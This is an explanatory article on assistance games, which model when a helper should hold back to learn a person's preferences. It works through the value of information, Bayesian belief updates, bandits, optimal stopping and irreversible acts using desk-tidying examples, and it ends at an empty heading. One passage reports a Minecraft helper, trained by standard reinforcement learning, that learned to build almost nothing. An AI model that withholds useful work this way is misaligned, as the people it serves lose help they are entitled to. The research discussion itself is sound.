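# When a helper should hold back to learn what a person wants

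## What does it mean for a helper to hold back in order to learn?

A helper, whether a human, a robot or a program, usually has an incomplete idea of what the person being helped wants. A new secretary does not know which letters the boss wants to see, and a program that drafts emails lacks information about how formal they should be. The helper can act on its best guess, or it can hold back, giving less help now than that guess would allow in order to learn the person's preferences and help better later. Most of the exact results on when holding back is worthwhile come from a mathematical model called the assistance game. Holding back also raises an ethical issue, because someone goes without help while the helper learns.

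### A stranger's desk

Suppose a helper has to tidy the desk of someone it has never met. The desk has a laptop, three piles of paper, some old food and a Lego sports car that clearly took someone hours to build.

A helper can learn some of what the owner wants without contacting them. The car example comes from *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), in which a robot took close-up photographs of whatever it could not judge from a distance and a language model then chose what to do. The robot left the car intact, threw out a browning, half-eaten banana and kept an unopened can of yerba mate. The helper can also learn from the layout of the desk. Shah's 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argued that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a helper can infer some of their preferences from the room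 before anyone acts or speaks. This method works best for learning what the helper should not disturb. A helper that uses only this method barely touches anything, because the preferences it infers favour leaving the desk exactly as it is.

Only the owner can say whether the three piles are a filing system or a mess, and the helper has four ways to find out.

The helper can watch the owner work. If she takes a sheet from the left-hand pile, signs it and puts it on the right, the helper can infer that the left pile needs her signature and the right pile is already signed. Watching takes none of her attention, but she has to do the work herself. It is also slow, because she won't handle every object on the desk in an ordinary morning.

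Asking is quicker, and a question can address exactly what the helper is unsure about. However, each question interrupts the person and takes effort to answer. A single question about the piles would be little trouble, but answering forty, one per object, would take her longer than tidying the desk.

The helper can also try something and see how she reacts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a program to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one episode, the program built the walls too tall. The player broke off a single block, and the program worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks itself. With trials, the person has to live with the mistake and correct it, which on a desk could mean a minute of re-sorting or a lost contract. A trial counts as holding back only if the helper chooses it in order to learn. If merging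 two piles is also the helper's best guess at what she wants, the helper can learn from doing it without giving anything up.

Finally, the helper can wait for information that will arrive anyway. For example, the owner may always leave instructions when she gets back from lunch at two. The only drawback of waiting is delay, but delay can be serious. If she has visitors at one, tidying at two is no use to her, even if the helper then knows exactly what she wants.

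### The assistance game

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that watches a person pursue a goal it cannot observe and picks actions to reduce the person's total effort. Their much longer 2014 article of the same title developed this into the "hidden-goal" model, in which the helper observes everything about the world except the person's goal.

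*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) approaches the same problem from inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The paper identifies two faults in this method as a way to build helpful robots. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts their goals will end up trying to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if unobserved, teaches the robot poorly. She would teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are, while the robot asks about the buttons and makes a few bad cups. The paper therefore models the interaction as a game in which the person is also a player. Researchers now mostly use "assistance game" for both lines of work.

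The game has these parts:

- S, the states the world can be in (here, where everything on the desk lies);
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person (H, for human) and to the helper (R, for robot);
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two act in state s;
- Θ, the preferences the person might have, and θ, the ones she does have;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, one number that goes to both players;
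- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior: how likely each starting state and each θ is before play begins;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the helper does not. At every step both see the state, both act, and each sees what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The helper's policy πᴿ can depend on all the states and actions so far but never on θ, while the person's policy πᴴ can depend on θ. Together they try to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

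J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

This formula doesn't reward the helper for learning itself. The helper gains from asking a question only if the answer improves its later help enough to outweigh the downside of asking. Likewise, the person has a reason to teach only because teaching gets her better help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out a small case that shows how strong that reason can be. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If only her own items counted, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making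 one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the optimal solution she does this whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

In this example the person, rather than the helper, accepts less now so that the helper can learn. The hidden-goal model cannot represent this behaviour, because it treats the person as part of the environment, with habits that the helper has to predict.

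### From a game to a belief

Treating the person that way does make the mathematics easier. Suppose the helper has a fixed model of her, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state for each θ. Then only the helper has decisions to make, and its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of acting over time when part of the state is hidden. The full state is the pair (s, θ). The helper sees s but never θ, which stays constant, and everything the person does is evidence about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to earlier work by Shah and others.

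Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved a separate result that is easy to confuse with this one. They showed that solving a POMDP can give the best *pair* of policies, as if a coordinator were choosing for both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator has to pick a complete rule telling the person what to do under every possible θ, and the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. With 5 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. The coordinator is still hypothetical, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, because nobody can program the person. A helper at a stranger's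 desk hasn't agreed on any signals with the owner, so the fixed model describes its position better.

In either version the helper's knowledge boils down to a belief b(θ), a probability for each thing the person might want. When she takes action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ̃)

where the sum runs over every candidate θ̃. Each candidate gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what she did. The helper can then forget the history, because the current state and the belief hold everything it needs to act optimally.

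A myopic policy takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward, given its current beliefs about what the person wants. A helper holds back when it takes an action with a lower expected immediate reward because that action is likely to lead to beliefs that help it earn more reward later.

How often a helper needs to hold back depends on how much the person reveals without being asked. Fern and colleagues observed that people pursuing a goal often reveal it within a few moves, even if the assistant does nothing, and that a helper can then mostly ignore gathering information. They also noted that some goals stay hidden for longer, and that their model can treat asking the person a question as an action that changes only the helper's belief about the goal.

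### How a choice becomes evidence

Bayes' rule needs the model πᴴ, and so the helper has to assume something about how preferences turn into behaviour. If it assumes that people always do what is best for them, a single slip of the hand will rule out the truth for good. If it assumes they act at random, it learns nothing. The usual compromise is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

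πᴴ(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, ã; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward a person with preferences θ can expect after taking action a. The sum runs over all her possible actions ã, and β sets how reliably she picks better actions.

In the desk example, suppose the owner is either a keeper, who values filing an old receipt at 2 and binning it at 1, or a clearer, whose values are reversed. With β = 1, a keeper files a given receipt with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. With β = 0 she is equally likely to file it or bin it, and with β = 3 she files it 95% of the time. Suppose the helper starts out thinking the two types are equally likely, then sees her file one receipt. If it assumes β = 1, its belief that she is a keeper rises to 0.73, and a second filed receipt raises it to 0.88. If it assumes β = 3, the first receipt alone raises it to 0.95. The helper is more confident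 after the same first receipt only because it assumes that she follows her values more reliably.

A higher β does not always help either. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β in a simulated navigation task, the robot did best at an intermediate value. It learned nothing from the demonstration when β was very low, and when β was very high, many different preferences predicted the same path, so the person could not show which was hers.

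*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of that second trouble. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder of A would always do that, and a builder of B would do it half the time, so the move can at most double the odds in favour of A. If the robot first gave shape A probability b, it now gives it at most 2b / (1 + b). A robot that started at 0.25 is now at 0.4 at most, so it goes on to build B. Whenever b starts below one third, nothing the person can do at that point will stop the robot from building B, however rational it takes her to be. The paper's solution is to have the robot assume that she chooses her moves knowing how it will interpret them.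 A block at the side then becomes a signal for A. Without some such assumption, a helper can watch closely and still not learn what the person wants.

### Bandits and regret

Desks get untidy again, so the helper will face the same choice repeatedly. The simplest model of repeated choice is the bandit, named after the slot machine. The chooser has several options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know, and it pulls one arm each round. Exploring means pulling an arm to learn about its payoff, and exploiting means pulling the arm that currently looks best. Simpkins, de Callafon and Todorov, in *Optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation*, pointed out that minimising a single cost can in principle produce both kinds of action, much as the single reward in an assistance game produces both teaching and learning. This is difficult in practice because the chooser has to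 account for its own uncertainty at every step.

A helper's regret is the total rating it loses, on average, by not using the best option every time. Suppose the owner would rate one layout of her desk at 8 on average and another at 6. A helper that tries each for five evenings and then keeps the better one has a regret of 10 after a hundred evenings, because it loses 2 points on each of the five evenings it uses the worse layout. A helper that uses the worse layout every evening has a regret of 200.

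Any such figure depends on the ideal the helper is measured against, and papers use different ideals. Fern and colleagues compared their assistant with an oracle that knows the person's goal. Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, used a harder standard, the best pair of policies that the person and helper together could have followed in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of that standard, about 63%, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Because their standard is harder, falling 37% short of it is not comparable to falling 37% short of an oracle that only knows the goal.

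Helping also differs from an ordinary bandit problem, in which the chooser sees the payoff, because the helper cannot see how pleased the person is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that sees only what a person chooses while she is still finding out what she likes. Her early choices are partly experiments. If she files everything by colour for a week, she may love the system or may just be trying it out, and a helper that assumes she already knows what she likes will mistake the experiment for a preference.

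### Learning and caution

A helper may leave something alone out of caution rather than to learn. Suppose a loose sheet of paper is rubbish with probability 0.9 and a contract otherwise. Binning it gains 1 if it is rubbish and loses 20 if it is a contract, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. The helper should therefore leave the sheet where it is, even if the owner has moved abroad and no one will ever find out what it was.

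Now suppose a helper finds a stack of magazines that the owner probably (70%) wants in date order. Sorting them by date is worth 5 to her if that is right and 1 if it is not, since even the wrong order is better than a heap. The average value is 3.8, so a helper with no prospect of learning more should sort them by date. But if the owner will be back in ten minutes, the helper can wait, ask, and get the full 5. Waiting is better as long as the delay and the question together take away less than 1.2 of that value. A helper that is holding back to learn will start sorting if it loses the chance to learn more, whereas the cautious helper will still do nothing.

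A good deal of sensible robot behaviour does not count as learning by this test. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot clearing a desk waits until nobody is sitting there, sends a notification that needs no reply, throws away an empty orange-juice bottle and leaves a laptop and its power bank alone. The robot is being considerate and careful, but it learns nothing new about what the owner wants by holding back.

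Control engineers separated caution from probing decades before assistance games were formalized. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) studied how to steer a system when the strength of one's own controls is uncertain. They split the expected cost of an action into a part that ignores uncertainty, a "caution" part for uncertainty the action cannot reduce, and a "probing" part that shrinks when the action yields better estimates for later. In their main example, caution favors a small push because a large one is riskier, while probing favors a large push because it is more informative. The caution part outweighed the probing part in six of their seven test cases. In the seventh, the controller's best estimate was that its controls had no effect. Four of the five approximate methods they compared therefore did nothing at the first step, learned nothing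 from it, and ended with an average cost of 24.1. The method with the probing term pushed the system to learn how it would respond, which lowered the average cost to 18.7. The best first push they found by simulation gave 17.6.

Learning may require a helper to do more, and one that does nothing may gain neither reward nor information. One of the rules that Fern and colleagues used picks actions as if all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step. It therefore puts no value on information, yet it often chooses to do nothing when the goal is unclear, because doing nothing does no harm. Laidlaw and colleagues saw a more extreme version in Minecraft. A helper trained by a standard reinforcement learning method learned early that placing or breaking a block was usually a mistake, and it ended up building almost nothing. The simulated player took 203 building actions with its help and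 200 without it. Laidlaw and colleagues' own program predicts what the player will do next and takes its uncertainty about the goal into account when it plans. With that program's help, the player took 158 building actions, and the program built about a quarter of the house itself.

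## When is information about preferences worth the delay?

A helper deciding whether to hold back needs to know how much an observation would improve its later help. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. The helper can calculate it before observing anything, because it only needs to know how likely each possible result is and what it would do after each one.

### The value of an observation

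Suppose a helper has to choose an action a, and U(a, θ) measures how good that action is for a person with preferences θ. If it chooses now, the most it can expect is

V(now) = maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) ]

If it first makes an observation with possible results y, it can choose a different action after each result, and it can expect

V(after) = Σ P(y) · maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) | y ]

where the sum runs over the possible results. The value of information is V(after) − V(now). The helper should observe if this is more than the cost of observing, which includes the help the person misses as well as any time or attention the observation takes from her.

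If the observation is free, it can't lower the expected value. Call the best action now a*. Then

Σ P(y) · maxₐ E[ U(a, θ) | y ] ≥ Σ P(y) · E[ U(a*, θ) | y ] = E[ U(a*, θ) ] = V(now)

The inequality holds because the best action after each result is at least as good as a*, since the helper can always ignore what it saw and choose a* anyway. The first equality holds because averaging over all the results gives back the original expectation. The value of information is zero if a* is still a best action after every possible result, and positive otherwise.

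I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. Skyrms found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s (*The Value of Knowledge*), and Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931, as Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the formula in *Value of Information* to decide when a language model should question its user, and they trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

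The result holds on average, so an accurate observation can still mislead in a particular case. Suppose the owner of a desk likes her papers in date order, but on the one morning the helper watches, she is sorting them by client for her tax return. The helper would have done better not to look. But it can't know in advance which mornings will be misleading, and if its probabilities are right, the useful mornings make up for the misleading ones.

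The proof also depends on assumptions that Skyrms sets out. Looking must not change what the helper is looking at, or the actions open to it afterwards. Skyrms's counterexample is a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up. The helper must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then pick the best action. A helper that expects to draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence may be better off without it. The same is true of a helper that has a wrong model of the person and doesn't know it.

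The last assumption is that the helper's choice is not evidence about the facts. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Evidential decision theory ranks actions partly by what they indicate about facts that are already settled. As Skyrms shows, a player who follows it will refuse a free look inside the closed box. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever the closed box held, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty.

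### Two layouts for a desk

Suppose a helper lays out someone's desk every morning. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that she wants layout A and a 0.3 probability that she wants layout B. The right layout is worth 10 a day to her, the wrong one −10, and an untouched desk 0. Assume for now that the helper learns nothing about her preference from laying out the desk.

If the helper acts on its guess, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 a day, or 4n over n days. If it spends the first day watching her and learns for certain what she wants, it gets nothing that day and 10 on each later day, for a total of 10(n − 1). It should guess if there is only one day. Over two days, watching yields 10 and guessing is expected to yield 8, and each further day adds 6 to the difference.

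That 6 is the value of knowing her preference for one day. It is also the helper's expected regret from guessing, since the guess is wrong 30% of the time and a wrong layout is 20 worse than the right one. *Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to model when people ask for clarification. No observation can be worth more than 6 a day here, so if finding out would lose more value than that over the days remaining, the helper can act without doing so.

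Watching is rarely perfect. Suppose it indicates the right layout only 80% of the time, whichever one she prefers. A helper that follows the indication then earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 a day, or 6(n − 1) in total. This ties with guessing at three days and wins from four, by 18 to 16. Small losses of reliability have a large effect on how long the helper needs to recover the lost day:

| How often watching indicates the right layout | Reward per later day | Gain per later day over guessing | One day of watching wins from |
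|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | 2 days |
| 90% | 8 | 4 | 3 days |
| 80% | 6 | 2 | 4 days |
| 75% | 5 | 1 | 6 days |
| 70% | 4 | 0 | never |

At 70% reliability, the gain disappears. If the helper sees a sign that she prefers B, its belief that she prefers A falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so A is still as good a choice as any. If it sees a sign that she prefers A, it becomes more confident in A. Either way it chooses A, a day later than it could have. The same is true for any reliability from 70% down to 50%, the point at which watching is no better than tossing a coin.

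A helper may not know how many days the job will last. If the job has a probability γ of continuing after each day, guessing yields 4 / (1 − γ) on average and watching perfectly for a day first yields 10γ / (1 − γ), so watching is better whenever γ is above 0.4. If watching is only 80% reliable, γ has to be above two thirds. The job lasts 1 / (1 − γ) days on average, which is 1.67 days and 3 days at those two thresholds, the same break-even lengths as in the calculation with a fixed number of days. The arithmetic is also the same if γ is an ordinary discount factor and the person cares less about later days, so heavy discounting favours guessing just as a short job does.

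Higher stakes don't automatically favour learning. If every number in the example were ten times larger, watching would still be better from two days on, because the day of lost help would also be ten times more valuable. Stakes matter when the loss from learning doesn't grow with them. Suppose the helper can ask a question that takes no time away from the work but annoys the person, a loss of 3. At the original stakes, the answer is worth 6 a day, so the question is worth asking even for a single day. If the layouts were worth only 1 and −1, the answer would be worth 0.6 a day, and the question would be worth asking only if the job lasted more than five days.

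Stakes also matter when mistakes hurt the person more than good help benefits them. If a wrong layout were worth −30 instead of −10, acting on the guess would lose 2 a day on average. The helper would do better to leave the desk alone, so it would give up no help by watching.

The helper has no reason to hold back if it can learn as much by acting as by watching. Suppose the owner's reaction to the first day's layout reveals her preference as clearly as a day of watching would. Acting on the guess then yields 4 on the first day and 10 on every later day, which is 4 more in total than watching yields, however long the job lasts.

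That advantage can disappear if the first mistake does enough harm. Suppose that a wrong first layout destroys an arrangement she has built up over months, a loss of 50. Acting on the first day now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so waiting is better by 8 even though acting would teach the helper just as much. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from a first mistake is a little over 23.

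### Less doubt, same decision

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be useless to the helper. The usual measure of uncertainty removed is information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the helper's belief, counted in bits. Suppose the helper could ask the owner which of eight equally likely colours she prefers for her folders. Her answer would provide 3 bits, while her answer about the layout would provide only 0.88 bits, because the helper already leans towards A. A helper that chose its questions by information gain would therefore ask about the colour. But if the helper never buys folders, knowing the colour is worth nothing to it, while knowing the layout is worth 6 a day.

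A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" has a similar fault. A helper following it would be as quick to ask about a paper napkin as about a contract. Dong and colleagues criticise such thresholds for ignoring the stakes.

People seem to do better than this, at least roughly. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. The bar had either two or four drinks in each of two categories, such as cocktails and soft drinks. Participants knew either that the customer almost certainly wanted one category or that both were equally likely. With the longer list, they asked about the customer's preference more often when they were unsure of it. With the shorter list, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to recite the whole list instead. This fits the theory, because reciting a short list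 takes little effort and satisfies the customer either way, so learning which category the customer wants would hardly improve the answer.

In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. In some scenes a mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Their ratings rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there was any doubt about what the speaker meant. The ratings were no higher with three possible meanings than with two, and they rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would do more damage. A helper that calculated the value of information would surely respond much more strongly to the potential damage.

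### When to stop looking

After each day of watching, a helper can act or watch for another day. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies this kind of choice, where at each stage one can stop and act or accept some loss to learn more. It belongs to the wider subject of optimal stopping, the study of the best time to act when the decision can depend only on what one has seen so far. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the subject to Abraham Wald's work on statistical testing in the 1940s and includes problems such as when to accept an offer for a house or send a manuscript to the printer.

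The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give the best rule for choosing between two possibilities, A and B, when each observation reduces the payoff by the same amount. The helper acts on A once its belief in A is high enough, acts on B once that belief is low enough, and otherwise keeps observing.

A helper does better if it can decide after each observation whether to make another. The same notes analyse observations that either settle the matter or reveal nothing. Suppose a helper has to choose a permanent layout, a wrong choice loses 100, and its best guess is wrong with probability 0.3. It can visit the owner to see what she is doing, which makes her preference obvious half the time, but each visit adds 2 to the loss. Without visiting, the helper expects to lose 30. If it has to fix the number of visits in advance, the best number is three, and the expected loss including the visits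 falls to 9.75. If it can stop as soon as it knows her preference, but still makes at most three visits, the expected loss is 7.25. If it keeps visiting until it knows, it needs two visits on average, so the expected loss is only 4, but there is no upper limit on how much an unlucky helper might lose through repeated visits.

The same freedom breaks the tie in the desk example. With 80% reliability and three days, watching for one day and acting for two yields 12, the same as guessing. Suppose the helper can instead decide on the second day whether to watch again, and each day's sign is independent of the last. If the first day suggests A, the helper is 90% sure of A and should start work. If it suggests B, the helper is only 63% sure of B, because it began by favouring A. Acting on B for the two remaining days would yield 5.3, while watching again and acting on the last day would yield 6.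 This plan yields 12.3 on average, so watching first beats guessing with only three days, where before it needed four.

A helper can also stop too early by judging the value of each observation separately. Suppose the first day suggested A. A second day of watching will leave the helper either 97% sure of A or back at 70%. It will choose A in both cases, so the second day is worth nothing by the formula for a single observation. But if the second and third days both suggested B, the helper would switch to B. With thirteen or more days left, that possibility makes it worthwhile to keep watching.

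A helper can safely look only one step ahead if, once another observation stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. *Sequential Decisions* calls this the monotone case, and adds that the possible gains and losses must also be suitably bounded. It illustrates what can go wrong otherwise with a coin game in which each head slightly more than doubles the player's winnings and the first tail wipes them out. Another toss always has a higher expected value than stopping, so a player who looks only one step ahead will keep tossing until a tail comes up, and is certain to end with nothing. Similarly, a helper that always finds one more day of learning worthwhile may never act on what it has learned.

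These calculations start from a prior, such as the 0.7 for layout A, and a helper may have no good basis for choosing one. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, derives stopping rules for comparing two treatments when sampling is costly. The rules don't require a prior because they minimise the largest regret the experimenter could suffer.

### Irreversible acts

A helper that lays out a desk badly can usually fix it the next day, but some actions can't be undone. Economists worked out in the 1970s how this affects the case for waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to destroy public forests around Paris to build a ring road. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. In the same year, Kenneth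 Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar conclusion about developing land.

For example, a helper might be deciding whether to shred a box of its owner's old letters. Shredding them today would free up space worth 1 today. From tomorrow on, shredding is worth a further 10 if she has no use for the letters (probability 0.8) and −30 if she wanted to keep them (probability 0.2). Shredding them today is therefore worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 3. If the helper expects to learn nothing more, it should shred them today, because keeping them is worth 0 and waiting until tomorrow to shred them is worth 2.

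But suppose she will mention tomorrow whether she wants the letters. A helper that waits can then shred them only if she doesn't want them, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The chance to learn has raised the value of waiting from 2 to 8, and Arrow and Fisher called this increase of 6 the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax that someone who ignores future learning would have to put on the irreversible act to decide correctly. Shredding the letters at once would be justified only if the shelf space were worth more than 6 today.

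If she has visitors coming and the space is worth 7, the helper should shred the letters even though it might regret doing so. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible acts are always wrong. Waiting can be worse overall even though the quasi-option value is never negative.

This argument also requires the act to be irreversible. If the helper could take the letters back out of the bin tomorrow, binning them today would be worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, which is more than waiting. When information will arrive anyway and mistakes can be corrected without loss, the helper should act on its best guess.

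Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this quantity has the same form as the value of a company's option to postpone building a factory. In both cases, waiting is valuable only because the decision maker will learn something while the decision is still open.

How much this matters in practice varies a great deal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the effect justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the compensation people wanted for committing before they could learn more came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The Costa Rican result is relevant to a helper because the answer in the letters example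 depends heavily on the figure of −30. If the helper has misjudged how much she would miss the letters, a careful calculation of option value won't correct the mistake.

Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, one of the papers on a desk might be a form that must be mailed today. A helper that leaves everything alone until it understands the owner's filing system could miss that deadline and be unable to undo the mistake.

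The argument for waiting weakens further if the information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. They agree with earlier critics that such learning strengthens the case for doing at least some of the irreversible act. In the desk example, suppose a wrong first layout loses 50 and the helper can learn what the owner wants only by acting. Acting on its guess then loses 8 on average on the first day but lets the helper gain 10 on every later day, so over two or more days it is better than leaving the desk alone.

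But the helper may not have to risk the whole 50. Fisher and Hanemann note that much depends on how much of the act is needed to get the information. If the owner's reaction to one rearranged drawer reveals as much as her reaction to the whole desk, the helper should start with the drawer.

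## When can a helper help at once and learn along the way?

In the desk example, the helper had no reason to hold back once the owner's reaction to a layout revealed as much as a day of watching her. Fern and colleagues described a class of tasks in which something similar is always true. In these tasks, a helper can offer whatever looks most useful at each step, without ever planning to learn anything, and still do almost as well as if it had known the person's goal from the start.

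### Offers that are free to refuse

In their hidden-goal model, the person has one goal from a known list, and she and the helper take turns acting. This general model includes cases where a helper can achieve very little. The person may be so poor at the task on her own that her actions hardly depend on her goal, or she may ignore help that would have served her. The help may also leave her worse off than no help.

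The more restricted helper action model excludes these situations. Suppose the owner of the desk keeps eight folders in a cabinet with two drawers, two trays in each drawer, and two folders in each tray, so she reaches any folder in three moves. Before each move, the helper can start one for her, for instance by pulling out a drawer. If she needs that drawer, she saves one unit of effort. If she needs the other one, she opens it herself, with no more effort than she would have spent without a helper.

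In general, let Π(s, g) be the set of actions that a person with goal g finds acceptable in state s. The model assumes she is competent, so these actions do serve her goal. If the helper offers an action in the set, she takes it and the reward is 1. If it offers anything else, she takes some action from the set and the reward is 0. The offer has no other effect on the world. A helper that knew her goal would have every offer accepted, so any other helper's regret is the number of offers she refuses.

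### A limit on the number of refusals

Suppose the helper keeps a list C of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. At each step it offers the action that is acceptable under the largest share of C, weighting each goal by its prior probability P. This policy is myopic, because it only tries to get the next offer accepted. Fern and colleagues proved that the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. The proof can go like this:

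1. Suppose the helper offers action a, and the person refuses and does a* instead. Let A be the goals in C that make a acceptable, and A* the goals in C that make a* acceptable. Since the helper preferred a, P(A) ≥ P(A*).
2. Let C′ be the goals that are still possible after the refusal. They all make a* acceptable, so P(C′) ≤ P(A*) ≤ P(A).
3. None of the goals in C′ makes a acceptable, because she would then have taken the offer. So C′ and A don't overlap. Both lie inside C, and therefore P(C′) + P(A) ≤ P(C).
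4. Since C′ has no more probability than A, and the two fit inside C together, P(C′) ≤ P(C) / 2. Each refusal at least halves the probability of the remaining goals.
5. C starts with probability 1, so after n refusals it has at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g never leaves C. Hence P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, which means n ≤ log₂(1 / P(g)).
6. Averaging over the goals, the expected number of refusals is at most Σ P(g) · log₂(1 / P(g)), which is the entropy of the prior in bits.

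With eight equally likely goals, P(g) is 2⁻³, so the person refuses at most three offers, however long the task is. If she needs twenty moves to reach her goal, she accepts at least seventeen offers. A helper that knew her goal from the start would get at most three more offers accepted, so holding back to learn her goal can't gain more than that.

The limit falls when some goals are much more likely than others. If the owner wants one particular folder 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.56 bits, and the helper averages at most 0.56 refusals. A helper that doesn't know these frequencies can treat all eight folders as equally likely and will still never get more than three refusals.

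No helper can do very much better in every task. In the cabinet, if all eight folders are equally likely, any helper has an even chance of being right at each of its three choices, which are the drawer, the tray and the folder. It will therefore average 1.5 refusals whatever its policy. For a larger cabinet of the same kind with |G| folders, the average is ½ log₂|G|, half the upper limit. Fern and colleagues did not determine where the true limit lies between these two values.

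Other arrangements are much easier. Suppose the eight folders stand in a row, and at each one the person either takes it or moves on to the next. A helper that always offers to move on is wrong at most once.

### What a plan to learn could add

The myopic policy is exactly optimal when a person has only one acceptable action in each state for each goal. She makes the same move whatever the helper offers, so the helper's choice of offer doesn't affect what it learns. This is still true if refusing an offer is a slight nuisance to her. The helper should then keep quiet when she is unlikely to accept, but only to avoid bothering her, because it learns nothing extra by keeping quiet.

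If she has several acceptable actions, the helper's offers do affect what it learns. Suppose she keeps copies of a document in both drawers. She takes the left copy because the helper has already opened that drawer, so the helper never finds out which drawer she would have opened herself. The best offer therefore depends on what each response would reveal. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for such problems. But the entropy limit still applies, so a helper that skips this calculation loses little.

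In the general hidden-goal model, however, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. To prove this, Fern and colleagues turned a family of hard logic puzzles into helping problems. The person's goal is to make one clause of a formula true. She sets half the variables at random, the helper sets the others, and the reward comes only at the end. Her moves don't depend on her goal, so the helper gets no useful evidence about it until it is too late to act. Fern and colleagues regarded such cases as pathological and expected real people to reveal far more about their goals.

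### Doors, dishes and folders

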